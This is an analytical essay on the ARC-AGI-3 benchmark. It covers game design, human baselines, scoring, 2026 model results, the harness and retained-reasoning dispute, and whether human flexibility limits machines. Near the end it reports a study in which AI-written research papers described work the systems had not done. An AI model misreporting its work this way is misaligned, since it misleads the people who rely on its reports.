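In four-in-a-row, people and models know the rules and the goal before the first move. The games in ARC-AGI-3 come with neither, so players have to use some of their moves to find out what the keys do and how to win. The benchmark also has results for the newest models, which the research on chains of thought lacks. The best score rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 100% in November. How much this rise shows about flexible thinking depends on what the score measures and on the software used with the model.

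### The games and the people who tested them

Each game uses a 64 by 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. The player has up to five keys and an undo button, and in some games can also click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes are no advantage. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the designers assumed only very basic knowledge, such as that objects persist, that one shape can be inside another, and that some objects act with intent. They left out words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go".

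Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and teaches the basic controls, while later ones combine what the player has learned. The designers aimed to reject any level after the first that random key presses would solve more than once in 10,000 attempts. They also checked that the games differed, and considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was no more than half the combined length of two separate solutions.

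The 135 games form three sets. Anyone can play the 25 public games. The ARC Prize Foundation uses 55 semi-private games to test commercial models and keeps another 55 fully private for its annual competition. The public games are deliberately easier and share few mechanics with the other two sets, and developers can study them as long as they like. The Foundation released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human players' actions. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) reports that an agent built on GPT-5.6 also scored 100% on them in August 2026. A month earlier, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on the semi-private games. The Foundation therefore leaves public scores off its official leaderboard.

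The Foundation had 486 members of the public try 414 candidate games at a testing centre in San Francisco. Each session lasted 90 minutes, and participants received $115 to $140 for coming and $5 for each game they solved. Ten people tried each game, and the Foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level.

The Foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that some people solved each game, not that a typical person can solve them all. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI series, wrote on Hacker News that two to eight of the ten testers completed each game, usually five or more.

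Successful attempts took a median of 8.1 minutes and failed ones 5.9, so people tended to stop sooner when they were failing, as they did on the older ARC puzzles. A few testers moved quickly from game to game, leaving hard ones for easier ones. The Foundation attributed this to a misunderstanding of the incentives and excluded their sessions. But leaving a hard game early can be a sensible use of time for someone who has 90 minutes and can earn $5 per game, so the exclusion may have removed some evidence of human flexibility.

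### How the score works

The score compares the number of actions an AI system takes with a human baseline. For each level, the Foundation ranks the people who completed it by how many actions they used and takes the middle person, or the slower of the middle two. If that person used h actions and the AI system used a, the score for the level is

S = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

*VISTA* (2026), a study of a visual harness, gives the official rule in this form. If the baseline is 20 actions, a system that takes 40 scores 25%, and one that takes 200 scores 1%. A system that takes 10 would score 400%, but scores are capped at 115%. In official tests, the Foundation stops a run when it reaches five times the human baseline on a level, mainly to save money, so the lowest score for completing a level is 4%.

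Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the score, the second 2/15, and so on up to 5/15. A system that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores

(1 + 2 + 3) / 15 = 40%

A system that completes all five levels but takes twice as many actions on each scores 25%. A low score can mean that a system fails the later levels, or that it solves every level but takes many actions to do so. A game's total score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so high efficiency on early levels doesn't make up for failing later ones.

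Critics objected to these choices when AI scores were still tiny. momom2, a pseudonymous writer, accused the Foundation of designing the measure to guarantee high human scores, punish anything worse and hide anything better. The baseline is demanding because it leaves out testers who fail. If five of ten testers complete a level, the baseline is the middle one of those five, who did better than seven of the ten. In the Hacker News comment, Chollet described an even stricter baseline, the second-best tester. A score of 0.5% is therefore not a comparison with the average person, and a system that scores near 100% by meeting such a baseline has done better than most testers.

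A model loses no points for reasoning between moves or using its own tools, so it can replace trial and error with thought. People also lost no points for thinking, but the testers had to complete each game in about 20 minutes.

### Scores below 1%

In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest among the models, with 0.50% on the semi-private games. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 0.20% and xAI's Grok 4.20 0.10%. A much smaller program had scored 12.58% in a preview competition the year before, but on only three hidden games. It learned which actions would change the screen and tried as many of them as it could, so that it might win by chance.

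Two slightly later models did no better. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, which draws on 160 recorded runs and the accompanying reasoning. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes these findings.

The most common error was failing to combine observations about what single actions did. In one game, the player has to reproduce a small picture by pouring paint from a container. Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth step that one key rotated the container, and by its sixth that another poured the paint, but it never inferred that it should turn the container to the right side before pouring. In another game, it found the right way to rotate and place objects, but pursued the wrong target and tracked a progress bar that didn't exist.

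The models also mistook new games for familiar ones such as Tetris, Frogger and Pong. GPT-5.5 mistook a game about key combinations for Breakout, in which a player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, and wasted its moves on that theory. This resembles the Einstellung effect, except that the familiar idea did not work.

The Decoder comments that a person who knew Breakout would almost never make this mistake. The player who thought a pipe was for teleporting gives some reason to doubt that. The more important difference is probably that this player dropped the idea after trying it, whereas GPT-5.5 kept acting on its theory. But these examples don't show how often either happens. The models failed nearly all the semi-private games, and the recordings by Liu and colleagues leave out people who clung to a wrong theory until they gave up.

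AI systems may have struggled partly because they had trouble perceiving the games. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes text versions of five public games, in which short strings of characters replaced the coloured grid. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every level of all five, and people no longer needed fewer steps than the model. The translation was not exact, however, because some of the puzzles depend on spatial layout. The Foundation had concluded that perception was not the limiting factor, because Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a version of one public game with a specially built harness and 0.0% without it. That result shows that a model can solve a game through the usual interface with enough help, but the interface may still hinder a model without help.

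### Reasoning that disappears after each move

Scores rose quickly in July. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, about 18 times GPT-5.5's score. Two weeks later, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%. OpenAI replied that the test had put its model at a disadvantage.

The dispute is about memory. Each move is a separate request to the model, which receives nothing from earlier requests except what the harness resends. Suppose a model presses a key, sees a shape turn, and reasons for 2,000 tokens before concluding that the shape must face a gap to pass through. If it replies only with the next key and the harness discards the reasoning, the model has to work out the rule again on the next move or play without it.

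With retained reasoning, the software keeps the model's chain of thought from one move to the next, so the record soon becomes very long. A single screen has 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells, so a hundred screens written out in full contain 409,600 numbers, plus everything the model wrote about them. Compaction shortens the record by replacing older parts with a summary, whereas simpler software deletes them.

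OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol with both settings and got 38.3%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI compared this with Opus 5's 30.2%, but the comparison is doubtful. Lehmann and Vahdati report the same 38.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games, while the Foundation's score for Opus 5 comes from the harder semi-private games. For the same reason, the rise from 7.8% to 38.3% does not measure the effect of the two settings alone.

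Chollet accepted part of OpenAI's argument. He thinks a harness should not count if it was built for the benchmark or contains knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that every customer can use, even if they differ between companies, as long as the tester reports the settings and the cost.

### GPT-6 Astra in September

The ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's next large model, GPT-6 Astra, in two setups defined in its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. In the standard harness, the model chooses which notes to keep, and only those notes carry forward through the game. The provider adapter preserves the model's reasoning state between requests and compacts long conversations. Astra's best score on the semi-private games was 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter.

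The table shows results from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* at four reasoning effort settings, with the total cost of each run.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider adapter | Cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

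More effort made the runs cheaper. In the standard harness, going from medium to maximum effort raised the score by 24 points and cut the cost by almost half. The Foundation attributes the savings to a model solving the games in fewer actions, and so needing fewer requests, when it thinks harder. For example, a model that writes 1,000 tokens per move and needs 200 moves writes 200,000 tokens, but if it writes 2,000 per move and needs only 60 moves, it writes 120,000. Judged by the value of computation, the medium setting was the worse choice because thinking less at each step led to more thinking later.

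With the adapter, the effort setting hardly affected Astra's score. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Astra still scored 96.7% with reasoning effort set to none. Extra reasoning apparently helped much less once the model could build on its earlier work.

The Foundation reports that Astra also used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. This figure must come from the adapter runs or cover only the levels Astra completed, because a system that beat the median person on 96% of all levels would score far more than 62.7%. The launch figures also need some care because Constantin's article mentions later revisions to five published metrics. The article's subheading attributes these revisions to OpenAI, but its summary attributes them to ARC Prize.

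The recorded reasoning gives some idea of how Astra saved moves. According to ARC Prize, it turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic models, in which logical rules described the mechanics, and it invented its own shorthand for keeping track of the state and planning. The paint game that defeated Opus 4.7 shows why this helps. In simplified form, it has two rules:

- The first key turns the container by a quarter turn.
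- The second key paints the side that the container faces.

A player who has written down both rules can work out, without experimenting, that painting the opposite side takes three actions, two turns and one pour. Opus 4.7 had discovered what both keys did within six steps but did not combine the two facts. *Schema* (2026) seeks a similar benefit through the software around a model. It describes an agent that writes programs to represent an unknown game, and tests the agent on the public games.

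How Astra dealt with its wrong theories can't be determined from the number of actions alone. It may have guessed right more often than people do, or it may have considered and rejected many theories in its reasoning, where mistakes don't add to the number of actions. Liu and colleagues counted how often people's attempts failed and how often they recovered. A similar count for Astra's moves and reasoning would allow a comparison of how readily people and the model revise their theories.

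It is also unclear whether Astra thought more or less than people did. A successful human attempt took about eight minutes, but there is no natural way to convert minutes into tokens. Cost allows a rough comparison, although computing prices change quickly and don't measure mental effort. The 99.9% run cost an average of about $340 a game over 55 games, while the testers, who tried about nine games per session, earned somewhere between $13 and $21 a game. This difference makes it hard to argue that Astra was as efficient in its thinking as in its moves.

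### The results of 4 December

Other companies soon caught up. The Foundation announced the results of its annual competition on 4 December 2026, and Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports them along with new scores for commercial models. The adapter figures in the next table come from ARC Prize's *Results*. That list does not name the harness, but its scores for GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 Argon match Faisal's adapter scores. Claude Fable 5.2's listed score differs from the 81.2% it got with the standard harness, so it must also come from something else.

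| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100.0% | 29.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |

A score of 100% means that GPT-6.2 Astra completed every level of every game and was on average at least as efficient as the human baseline in each game. Because of the cap, we can't tell from the score how far the model exceeded that baseline, if at all.

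Smaller and cheaper models remained far behind. On the Foundation's list, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 72.4%, xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 10.1% and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8%. The ability to play these games well is therefore recent and uneven, even among models one company released within weeks of each other.

In the competition, teams submitted systems they had built for these games that could run offline. Tufa Labs won with 72.56%. Yi-Chia Chen, with the Fields Model Initiative, came second of 4,923 teams, 1.40 points behind, according to the press release *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*. These results cannot be compared directly with those of the commercial models, because the competition uses the fully private games. The $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed.

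### Two readings of the gap

Constantin attributes Astra's higher score to the harness, because the network was the same for both scores and only the software around it changed. Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort. On the 167 combinations of game and effort setting that Astra solved with both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.66 times as fast. Constantin also criticises a popular comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because Astra's score used the adapter and Sol's used the standard harness.

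That last criticism is clearly right. With the standard harness for both, the improvement was still very large for two months, from 7.8% to 62.7%.

The opposing view is that discarding a model's reasoning after each move is an unfair handicap, because the human testers kept theirs. A person who worked out on the tenth move that a key rotates the container still remembered that on the eleventh, and how they had worked it out. To test people under the same conditions as a model in the standard harness, an experimenter would have to erase their memory after every move and leave them only the notes they had chosen to write.

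The second reading is more convincing for comparing models with people. The adapter stores and shortens a record but contains no information about the games. Astra still had to discover the rules, guess the goal and plan its moves. In the Foundation's earlier experience, a specially built harness raised Opus 4.6 from 0.0% to 97.1% on one public game but left it at 0.0% on another. A harness that supplied the strategies should have uneven effects like these, but the adapter runs came close to a perfect score across the whole set of hidden games.

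The 96.7% score with no reasoning effort also suggests that retained reasoning is only part of the explanation, because a model that does little hidden reasoning has little to retain. Much of the benefit may come from a fuller record of what happened in the game. The winning paper in the 2026 competition also supports this idea. According to Faisal, Alexis Fox and colleagues gave a model a complete history of what it had seen and done, and let it search that history with code.

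The standard harness still tests whether a model can decide what is worth remembering, which matters for flexible thinking. Cheyette and colleagues found that people playing Minesweeper seemed to choose their next sub-problem with their limited memory in mind. Models in the standard harness face a related problem, and current ones differ a good deal in how well they cope, with scores of 49.8%, 70.3% and 81.2%. With the adapter, a model can avoid much of this problem. A person can't keep a nearly full record of every screen, so a perfect adapter score shows that a machine can match people's results, but not that it would do so with a memory like theirs.

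The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal software, which makes it the fairer way to compare models. Adapters differ between companies, so scores with adapters reflect the whole product rather than the model alone. Claude Fable 5.2 is ahead in the standard harness, while GPT-6.2 Astra is ahead with the adapters.

### Practice on similar games

Keeping games hidden prevents a model from memorising their solutions, but the model can still practise on thousands of games of the same kind. The Foundation believes that something like this happened with its older puzzles. A developer can have a model generate and solve new puzzles, check the answers automatically, and train the model on the successful reasoning. Repeating this millions of times might cover so many kinds of puzzle that few hidden ones would require anything new.

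The Foundation's evidence came from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The Foundation presented the puzzles as grids of numbers and did not mention ARC or any colours. The model's reasoning nevertheless matched 3 with green and 6 with magenta, as ARC puzzles do. This strongly suggests that ARC data was well represented in its training. It does not show whether the training was deliberate, or how much it improved the score.

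For ARC-AGI-3, the Foundation tried to make such practice less useful by giving the hidden games mechanics that rarely occur in the public ones. Even so, the scores alone can't show why they jumped from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months. The new model may be better at learning unfamiliar games in general, or it may have had more practice with games that have hidden rules.

A better test would control what the model practises on. *Witness* (2026) describes a benchmark that does this. Language models train by reinforcement learning on puzzle games whose rules are hidden, and then face two kinds of new games. Some combine rules from training in new ways, and others contain rules that were absent from training. Suppose a model has practised with one game in which doors need keys and another in which blocks slide until they hit a wall. A game with sliding blocks and locked doors tests whether the model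 can combine rules it has learned. A game in which two blocks swap places whenever they touch tests whether it can discover a new rule.

If practice helps only with the first kind, the model has learned a set of rules and how to combine them. If it also helps with the second kind, the model has learned something about how to investigate a game. *Witness* cites earlier work in which training on games improved performance beyond those games. It also cites HardcoreLogic, a benchmark of unusual variants of familiar puzzles, on which models did much worse than on the originals. Transfer is therefore possible, but a high score on one family of puzzles doesn't guarantee it.

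The same question applies to people, although less strongly. The player who thought of Mario's pipes had learned from other games what objects on a screen tend to do, and most of the Foundation's testers had probably played video games too. Practice does not disqualify a player, but it matters how much practice the player needed and how far it carries over. ARC-AGI-3 measures neither for a model, because it starts counting at the first move of a new game.

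## Whether human flexibility shows a limit on machines

The argument that machines face a limit has three premises: people allocate their thought flexibly, general problem-solving requires this flexibility, and current architectures lack it. A machine has now matched good human players at games it had not seen before, so failure at such games can no longer support the argument. The argument could still be right about general problem-solving, which includes much more than games.

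The evidence partly supports the first premise. People planned their routes through the spider's web almost as efficiently as possible, yet strong chess players kept looking at a familiar checkmate when a faster one was available. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, traces both the skill and the mistakes to the brain's limited computing power. The brain has to take shortcuts, which lead to errors, but it has also had to become very good at using the power it has. For the argument to hold, people only have to be good enough at this that their flexibility explains how they solve so many kinds of problem.

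### Does general problem-solving require it?

Griffiths's explanation also casts doubt on the second premise. People have less than a million hours to learn, one brain of fixed capacity, and no way to copy what they know directly into someone else's brain. Griffiths argues that these limits on time, computation and communication explain much of what seems distinctive about human intelligence, including fast learning, breaking problems into parts, and teaching. A machine need not share these limits, since its owner can buy more computing power and one copy can pass on everything it has learned to another.

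Griffiths therefore concludes that "forming subgoals is not a necessary part of intelligence". With enough computation, a system could plan all the way to the final goal. Go experts found some moves by AI programs alien because they could not see what each move was for. The Rubik's cube is another example. It can always be solved in 20 moves or fewer, but the fastest human solvers use about 50 because they memorise standard sequences and work through subgoals such as completing one side. Their method fits in a short booklet, whereas Griffiths describes the shortest solutions as entries in a gigantic lookup table.

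The reply is that no machine has enough computation for this approach to work in general. The number of possible sequences grows so quickly with each decision that extra speed helps little. With 30 options at each step, a computer a thousand times as fast can look only about two steps further ahead, since 30² is 900. Even the Rubik's Cube has about 4.3 × 10^19 arrangements, and a table with one byte for each would fill some 43 million one-terabyte drives. The Go programs didn't examine every sequence either. AlphaZero had no sub-goals a person could recognise, but its network directed the search towards a small fraction of the possible moves.

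How much a machine loses by being inflexible depends on which kind of flexibility it lacks. If a system faces 90 problems that take one unit of computation each and 10 that take 100 units each, giving each problem only what it needs uses 90 + 1,000 = 1,090 units. A system that can't tell the problems apart could still solve them all by giving each one 100 units, for a total of 10,000. That is about nine times as much computation, which a rich company might be willing to pay for. By contrast, a system that looks ten steps ahead and narrows 30 options to three at each step examines 3^10 = 59,049 sequences, while one that considers all 30 options at each step examines 30^10, or about 590 trillion, a gap too large for any budget to cover for long.

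The second premise is right that a general problem-solver has to select what to examine. It is less clearly right that the solver has to decide how long to think, and it is wrong if it means the solver needs sub-goals like a person's. Griffiths expects machines to resemble people more when they share human limits, as a space probe with little power and a slow connection to Earth would.

### Three ways an architecture could lack it

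The third premise could mean that the architecture can't express flexible allocation, that training hasn't yet produced it, or that a system has it only with added software. Only the first would be a limit that better training could not remove.

The best-known argument for such a limit concerns planning. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argued that language models cannot plan by themselves or check their own plans. Part of their argument is that a system that takes the same time to produce every token can't be doing principled reasoning on its own. Their example is a yes-or-no question about whether a theorem follows from a set of logical statements. There is no upper limit on how long the shortest proof might be, so a system that always answers after the same amount of computation must get some of these questions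 wrong.

This is correct about a model that answers in a single token, but a reasoning model can write thousands of tokens before it answers, and more for a harder question. Kambhampati and colleagues anticipated this reply and said that a chain of thought changes the original prompt or training. It does, but the network's layers stay the same, so their objection can't defend a claim about what those layers make possible. Both people and models with finite memory will still fail on some theorems.

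The rest of Kambhampati and colleagues' case was experimental, and in 2024 it was strong. Only about 12% of GPT-4's plans worked. Claude 3 Opus solved 356 of 600 problems about stacking blocks, but none of 600 when the actions and objects had misleading names, a change that would not affect a conventional planning program. The researchers took this as a sign that the models were retrieving plans that resembled the problem. GPT-4 did worse on a puzzle about colouring networks when it criticised its own answers, because it failed to recognise correct ones and replaced them with wrong ones. The researchers recommended using a model to propose plans and separate software to check them.

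Later models overturned the experimental part. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 newly generated tasks of eight kinds, based on an international planning competition. Some tasks had hundreds of blocks, compared with at most five in the older block-stacking problems. The models worked without tools, and a separate program checked every plan. In an obfuscated version of the tasks, random strings replaced all the names. The comparison program, Scorpion Maidu, had won a track of the 2023 competition and was given 30 minutes per task.

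| System | Tasks solved, ordinary names | Tasks solved, random names |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planning program) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised a familiar puzzle behind the random names, so memory may have helped. But it recognised only four of the eight kinds of puzzle, and it lost seven tasks on those four and seven on the others. It also wrote considerably more reasoning when the names gave no clues, which is a basic form of matching effort to difficulty. In the block-stacking tasks, it often put every block on the table and built the target from scratch. This method avoids most of the search, and although the plan can be much longer than necessary, any valid plan counted. The model was weaker on Sokoban, in which a player pushes boxes around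 a grid and can get one permanently stuck. It solved 15 of 45 Sokoban tasks, while Scorpion Maidu solved 22.

Training accounts for much of the change. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's jump probably came from training on problems that require reasoning. OpenAI doesn't publish its designs, so the architecture may have changed too, but the small agents in Crafter improved with a different training procedure on the same basic network. When a model spends half its budget on the first of six equal problems, the cause is therefore more likely to be a lack of suitable training than a limit in the architecture.

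The need for added software also varies between models. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) compares models on an established set of planning problems, with and without software built around a formal planning language. With the software, GPT-5-mini's average success rate rose from 76.6% to 91.6%, while Gemini-3-flash averaged about 97% either way. A system may need software only to keep what it has already worked out. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) supplies the like-for-like figure missing from the dispute over GPT-5.6 Sol. On the same public games, keeping the model's reasoning between moves and summarising older material raised its score from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the number of tokens it wrote to a sixth.

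Someone could reply that a model with such software is a different system, and that the model alone still lacks the ability. That is a reasonable distinction, but what counts as part of the model changes over time. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation expects the best ideas from harnesses to end up inside models, as happened with chain of thought, which began as a prompting technique. Architectures also change. The newsletter Latent Space describes GPT-6 Astra as "lightly looped", and if that is right, a limit on standard transformers might not apply to it.

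A transformer may still be unable to express some kinds of allocation that people use. But planning was the most prominent proposed example, and later language models could do it, so the third premise needs a new example before it can support a permanent limit.

### Two players who win equally often

A critic could accept that machines get the same results as people and still object to how they get them. Models playing four-in-a-row looked many moves ahead in their written reasoning, but this had little influence on the moves they chose. Astra's perfect games also cost far more than the human testers' games. But a different method does not obviously mean less ability.

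Two hypothetical players win equally often at a board game with 30 possible moves at each turn, and both look four steps ahead. The selective player considers three good candidates at each step, which makes 3^4 = 81 sequences. The exhaustive player considers all 30 moves at each step, which makes 30^4 = 810,000 sequences, but is fast enough to finish in the same time.

If the number of moves doubles to 60, the exhaustive player must examine almost 13 million sequences to look four steps ahead. With its old budget, it can look only three steps ahead. The selective player still needs to examine only 81 sequences, as long as its three candidate moves are still good. On this evidence, the selective player is the more general problem-solver.

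But suppose the rules change while the board stays the same, so that a line that used to win now loses. The exhaustive player can apply the new rule immediately. The selective player's sense of a promising move is now misleading, much as chess experts lose most of their advantage in remembering positions when someone scrambles the pieces. Until the selective player learns what to look for, they may do worse than before, and the exhaustive player is more general.

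We can settle the question by seeing how each one copes when the game changes, but not from their records at the original game or a description of their methods. François Chollet drew on this idea in 2019 when he proposed defining intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. ARC Prize's definition of artificial general intelligence applies the same idea, with human learners as the standard of comparison. By these definitions, a program that plays superb chess after millions of practice games is highly skilled but not necessarily very intelligent.

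The definition ranks the two players differently depending on whether efficiency is measured in practice or computation. If the exhaustive player needs no practice after the rule change and the selective player needs twenty games, the exhaustive player is more efficient with practice. If the selective player then returns to considering 81 sequences a move, that player is more efficient with computation. The definition needs a way to weigh practice against computation, and there is no obvious one. ARC-AGI-3 avoids the problem by counting only moves.

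Copying makes efficiency even harder to define. Suppose a machine takes 10,000 hours to learn a skill that a person learns in 100. If its owner copies the result to a million machines, the average learning time is 36 seconds per machine. The machine is a hundred times slower than a person if we count only the first learner, but ten thousand times faster if we average over all of them. The first learner is the right one to count when we want to know how a system will handle a problem that nobody has met before, because there is nothing yet to copy. This is a good reason to prefer Chollet's definition for general problem-solving, even though an employer might care more about the average.

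In real systems, efficient selection and generality don't always occur together. The planning program Scorpion Maidu and the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro solved similar numbers of the planning tasks. Scorpion Maidu typically needed seconds on one processor core, while language models like Gemini need large clusters of specialised chips. But Scorpion Maidu can do nothing until someone has described the problem in a formal language, whereas Gemini can also discuss the problem in English or write a poem about it.

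Systems with equal scores can also have different strengths. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built a program with no neural network that solved 13.33% of the public puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-3, for a small fraction of a cent each. They compare its score with the top three from the 2025 competition, although those came from a private set of puzzles. When they combined their program with the neural system that won in 2025, the combination did better than either alone, so each must have solved some puzzles that the other did not.

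A difference in method is a reason to test a system on altered problems, but it doesn't by itself show that the system is less able than people. The best evidence of such a limit would be a machine that matches people at a game but falls far behind them when the rules change, even though both have had the same amount of practice.

### The brain as an existence proof

The opposing argument is that the brain is a physical system that allocates thought flexibly, so a suitably designed machine could too. Flexible allocation suits this argument because the ability concerns only what a machine does. Someone may believe that a machine could never be conscious and still accept that it could decide which of two chess positions to study. Researchers can already write rules that approximate people's choices in several tasks, and the small neural networks trained on the H-shaped maze reconsidered their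 decisions much as people did. Anyone who thinks a machine can't have this ability would have to say which part of it a calculation can't reproduce.

The argument does not account for speed. A machine that reproduced everything a chess player's brain does, but took a year over each move, would lose every game on time. Allocating thought well is useful mainly because time is short, so the machine has to do the same processing about as fast as the brain. The brain shows that this speed is physically possible, but not that a computer chip can reach it.

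The argument also doesn't show how to build a machine with this flexibility. The sun shows that nuclear fusion can release energy, but it relies on its enormous gravity, so engineers have had to look for another way. The brain's abilities likewise depend on evolution, which is hard to repeat and which Griffiths compares to training on a large body of data before a person's own learning starts. Engineers could imitate the brain or replace evolution with text and reinforcement learning, but the existence of brains doesn't show whether either approach will work. The argument was as good in 1950 as it is now, so no one could have used it to predict when a machine would have this flexibility or whether that machine would be a transformer.

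Those who expect machines to do better than people need a reason beyond speed. A copy of a human mind that ran a thousand times as fast would reach its ordinary decisions much sooner, but it would see only about two steps further into a game with 30 options. A more promising advantage is that machines can share what they learn. If one of a thousand copies discovers which moves are worth examining, the others can use that knowledge without repeating the work. People also share what they learn, but slowly, through teaching and writing.

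### Proofs and ordinary research

Much of the work that people do, unlike most games, never shows whether a plan worked, and there the evidence is less favourable to machines. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. In November, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that newer models still fell short on every task of the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In research tasks, they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

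The models relied on a first attempt even though a second draft might have been much better. This may be because they are poor judges of research, rather than poor managers of their own effort. Their preference for their own work suggests this explanation, since a writer who can't see what is wrong with a draft has no reason to write another and would gain little from more time. Better judgement might therefore also improve how the models allocate effort.

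A study from Carnegie Mellon University fits this explanation. According to the news site Inc. Russia, nine AI systems each worked on 15 open problems from physics, chemistry and related fields, with no time limit. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions set by the scientists who supplied the problems. Many described work that the system had not done. DeepSeek V4 Pro spent an average of 19.5 hours on a problem and did badly, while GPT-6 Astra did best with a median of 1.3 hours. These are different models, so the comparison doesn't show how working longer would affect any one of them. Astra also judged all the papers, including its own, and scientists agreed with its verdicts on research quality only about two-thirds of the time.

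Over the same period, AI produced some of the most important results in mathematics. Faisal reports that Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. OpenAI produced a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how a fluid moves when an outside force acts on it. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, by the blogger thezvi, lists two open problems in theoretical physics that Claude Fable 5.2 solved.

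These results are hard to reconcile with the conclusion that current systems can't match people at difficult problems. Blind search couldn't have found these proofs. If each step had only 30 possible continuations, there would be about 3.5 × 10^29 sequences of 20 steps, and proofs of famous conjectures are far longer. Whoever or whatever found them had to choose promising lines of argument and abandon others. The Riemann proof is less clear evidence about machines alone, because Alpöge may have made some of those choices.

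Mathematical work is easier to check than a research article, because a proof is either valid or not and a program can often verify it. A model can try an approach, find the step that fails and go back. On a smaller scale, the models with a shared budget did better when an error message showed which programming problem needed more work. People also depend on visible failures to some degree, since they recover well from them but often miss a better option when nothing goes wrong. Still, Epoch's employees meet a standard on these tasks that the models do not, so people evidently have some way of judging unfinished work that the models lack or don't use.

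The ARC Prize team explains the successes in mathematics differently. According to Faisal, they say AI can now work exhaustively through open problems once someone has formalised them, and they see the remaining weakness as an "invention gap". Their next benchmark, ARC-AGI-4, is meant to test for this gap with tasks that require new ideas rather than known ones. They hope to release it in the first quarter of 2027.

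If there is a gap between humans and machines in invention, it differs from the gap in the original argument, which concerns how they allocate mental effort. A player allocates effort by choosing among possible thoughts, and the formula for the value of computation applies to a given list of possible computations. Invention adds new items to that list. A machine could therefore be very good at allocating its effort and still be unable to invent, in which case human flexibility in games would not be the right evidence for the limit.

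An invention test will also be hard to interpret. A proof of an open conjecture is new, but it may only combine known techniques in a new way, as many human inventions do. An idea that looks new to the person marking the test may have appeared in the model's training data. People reuse ideas too, and the research on beginners in new games explains how they apply simple heuristics but not how they come up with them. To show that a low score on ARC-AGI-4 reflects a difference between machines and people, the Foundation would have to give the same tasks to ordinary people and count how often they produce something new.
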